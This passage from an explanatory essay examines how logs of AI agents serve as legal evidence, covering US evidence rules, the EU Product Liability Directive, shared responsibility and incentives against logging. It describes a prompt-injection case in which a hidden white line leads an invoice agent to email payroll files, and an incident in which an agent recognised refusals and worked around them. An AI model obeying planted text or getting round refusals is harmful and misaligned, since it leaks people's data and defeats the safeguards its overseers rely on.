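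Courts may be stricter with a detector's result or an AI summary of the log. In 2025 a committee on US federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which Pustozerova and colleagues cite. It would apply the reliability test for expert opinions to some machine-generated evidence when no expert presents it. Under that rule, a firm relying on a flag like Copilot's XPIADetected might need to show how the classifier works and how often it is wrong, which Copilot's log does not record.

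### When the record is missing

US courts can also accept a missing log entry as proof that an event didn't happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such events. The opposing party can defeat this argument by showing that the logging was unreliable, as Copilot's was for part of 2025.

OpenAI had a similar failure with the audit logs of its API platform. In November 2025 it split one service into several and misconfigured one of them, so the log lost events from that service. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of log entries. It learned of the problem from a customer and opened an incident on 19 February 2026. A customer who used those logs to prove that nobody had changed its account in January would have relied on an incomplete log.

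If a firm loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a US federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the other side proves that the firm meant to deprive it of them and was not just careless.

EU law will be tougher in some cases under a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence as a court has ordered, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the directive's preamble gives a missing logging function as an example. Once Article 12 applies, the maker of an agent without the required logs could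 therefore lose a lawsuit as well as be fined. The directive covers claims by individuals for injury and certain losses of property or data, so it wouldn't help a firm using the agent recover its own costs from the developer.

### Cause and responsibility

Suppose the firm reruns Monday's job and the agent sends the payroll files only when the white line is present. Together with the lineage records, this would be strong evidence that the line caused the email, but several people and companies could still share responsibility:

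- The attacker wrote the line, but the firm may never find them.
- The supplier may have protected its email account badly.
- The firm gave an invoice agent access to payroll files and outgoing mail.
- The harness vendor may have promised a filter for hidden text.
- The model's developer may have known that the model often obeyed such text.
- The clerk may have approved the email.

The log can supply facts about most of them. The permissions field shows how much access the firm gave the agent, and the approval field shows how little the clerk could see. But a court decides responsibility on other questions, such as what each party promised, what risks it could have foreseen, and what a careful company would have done. Two courts could accept every entry in the log and still reach different results if the contracts differed.

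In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Criminal liability can also depend on what a person knew. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply to incidents like OpenAI's. One federal offence requires that a person intended to access restricted data and knew the access was unauthorised. The log may show that the agent recognised each refusal and worked around it, but that proves little about what anyone at OpenAI knew, and staff there seem to have learned of the breach almost two months later. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as records of earlier warnings about the same behaviour and of the decision to run the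 model without its usual safeguards.

### Whether detailed logs create liability

Companies have a reason not to keep such records, because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand a detailed log, and the log may show that someone ignored a warning or granted a permission they should not have. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting and sharing incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where concern about exposing confidential information led to under-reporting.

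Aviation shows that a duty to report can coexist with fair treatment of those who report. EU law requires pilots, engineers and others to report safety problems. It also requires identifying details to be removed from the reports, and it generally protects people from punishment for honest mistakes. This "just culture" doesn't cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

The aviation comparison fits the clerk better than the firm. Aviation's rules mainly protect individuals, and an airline that reports a fault may still have to compensate injured passengers. A similar rule for AI agents would encourage the clerk to admit that she clicked through a warning, but the firm would still fear a lawsuit. To remove that fear, a law would have to limit the use of incident reports in court. The law could still allow the underlying logs as evidence, so that victims could prove their claims.

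A log can also help the firm that keeps it. If the harness vendor had promised to remove hidden text, the stored input would prove that the filter failed. If the firm's mail rule had blocked the email, the log would show that nothing leaked. A firm without records may have to accept another party's version of events. And if it can't show which files the agent sent, it may have to tell every employee that their data may have leaked.

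This argument is good for careful firms but weak for careless ones, which can expect their logs to contain evidence against them. Penalties for destroying evidence don't change this much, because they generally don't apply to records a firm never made. A firm that expects to look bad is therefore safest if it never switches on detailed logging. Only a duty to create logs removes that option, and the AI Act's logging duty won't cover an ordinary office agent with access to the payroll folder.
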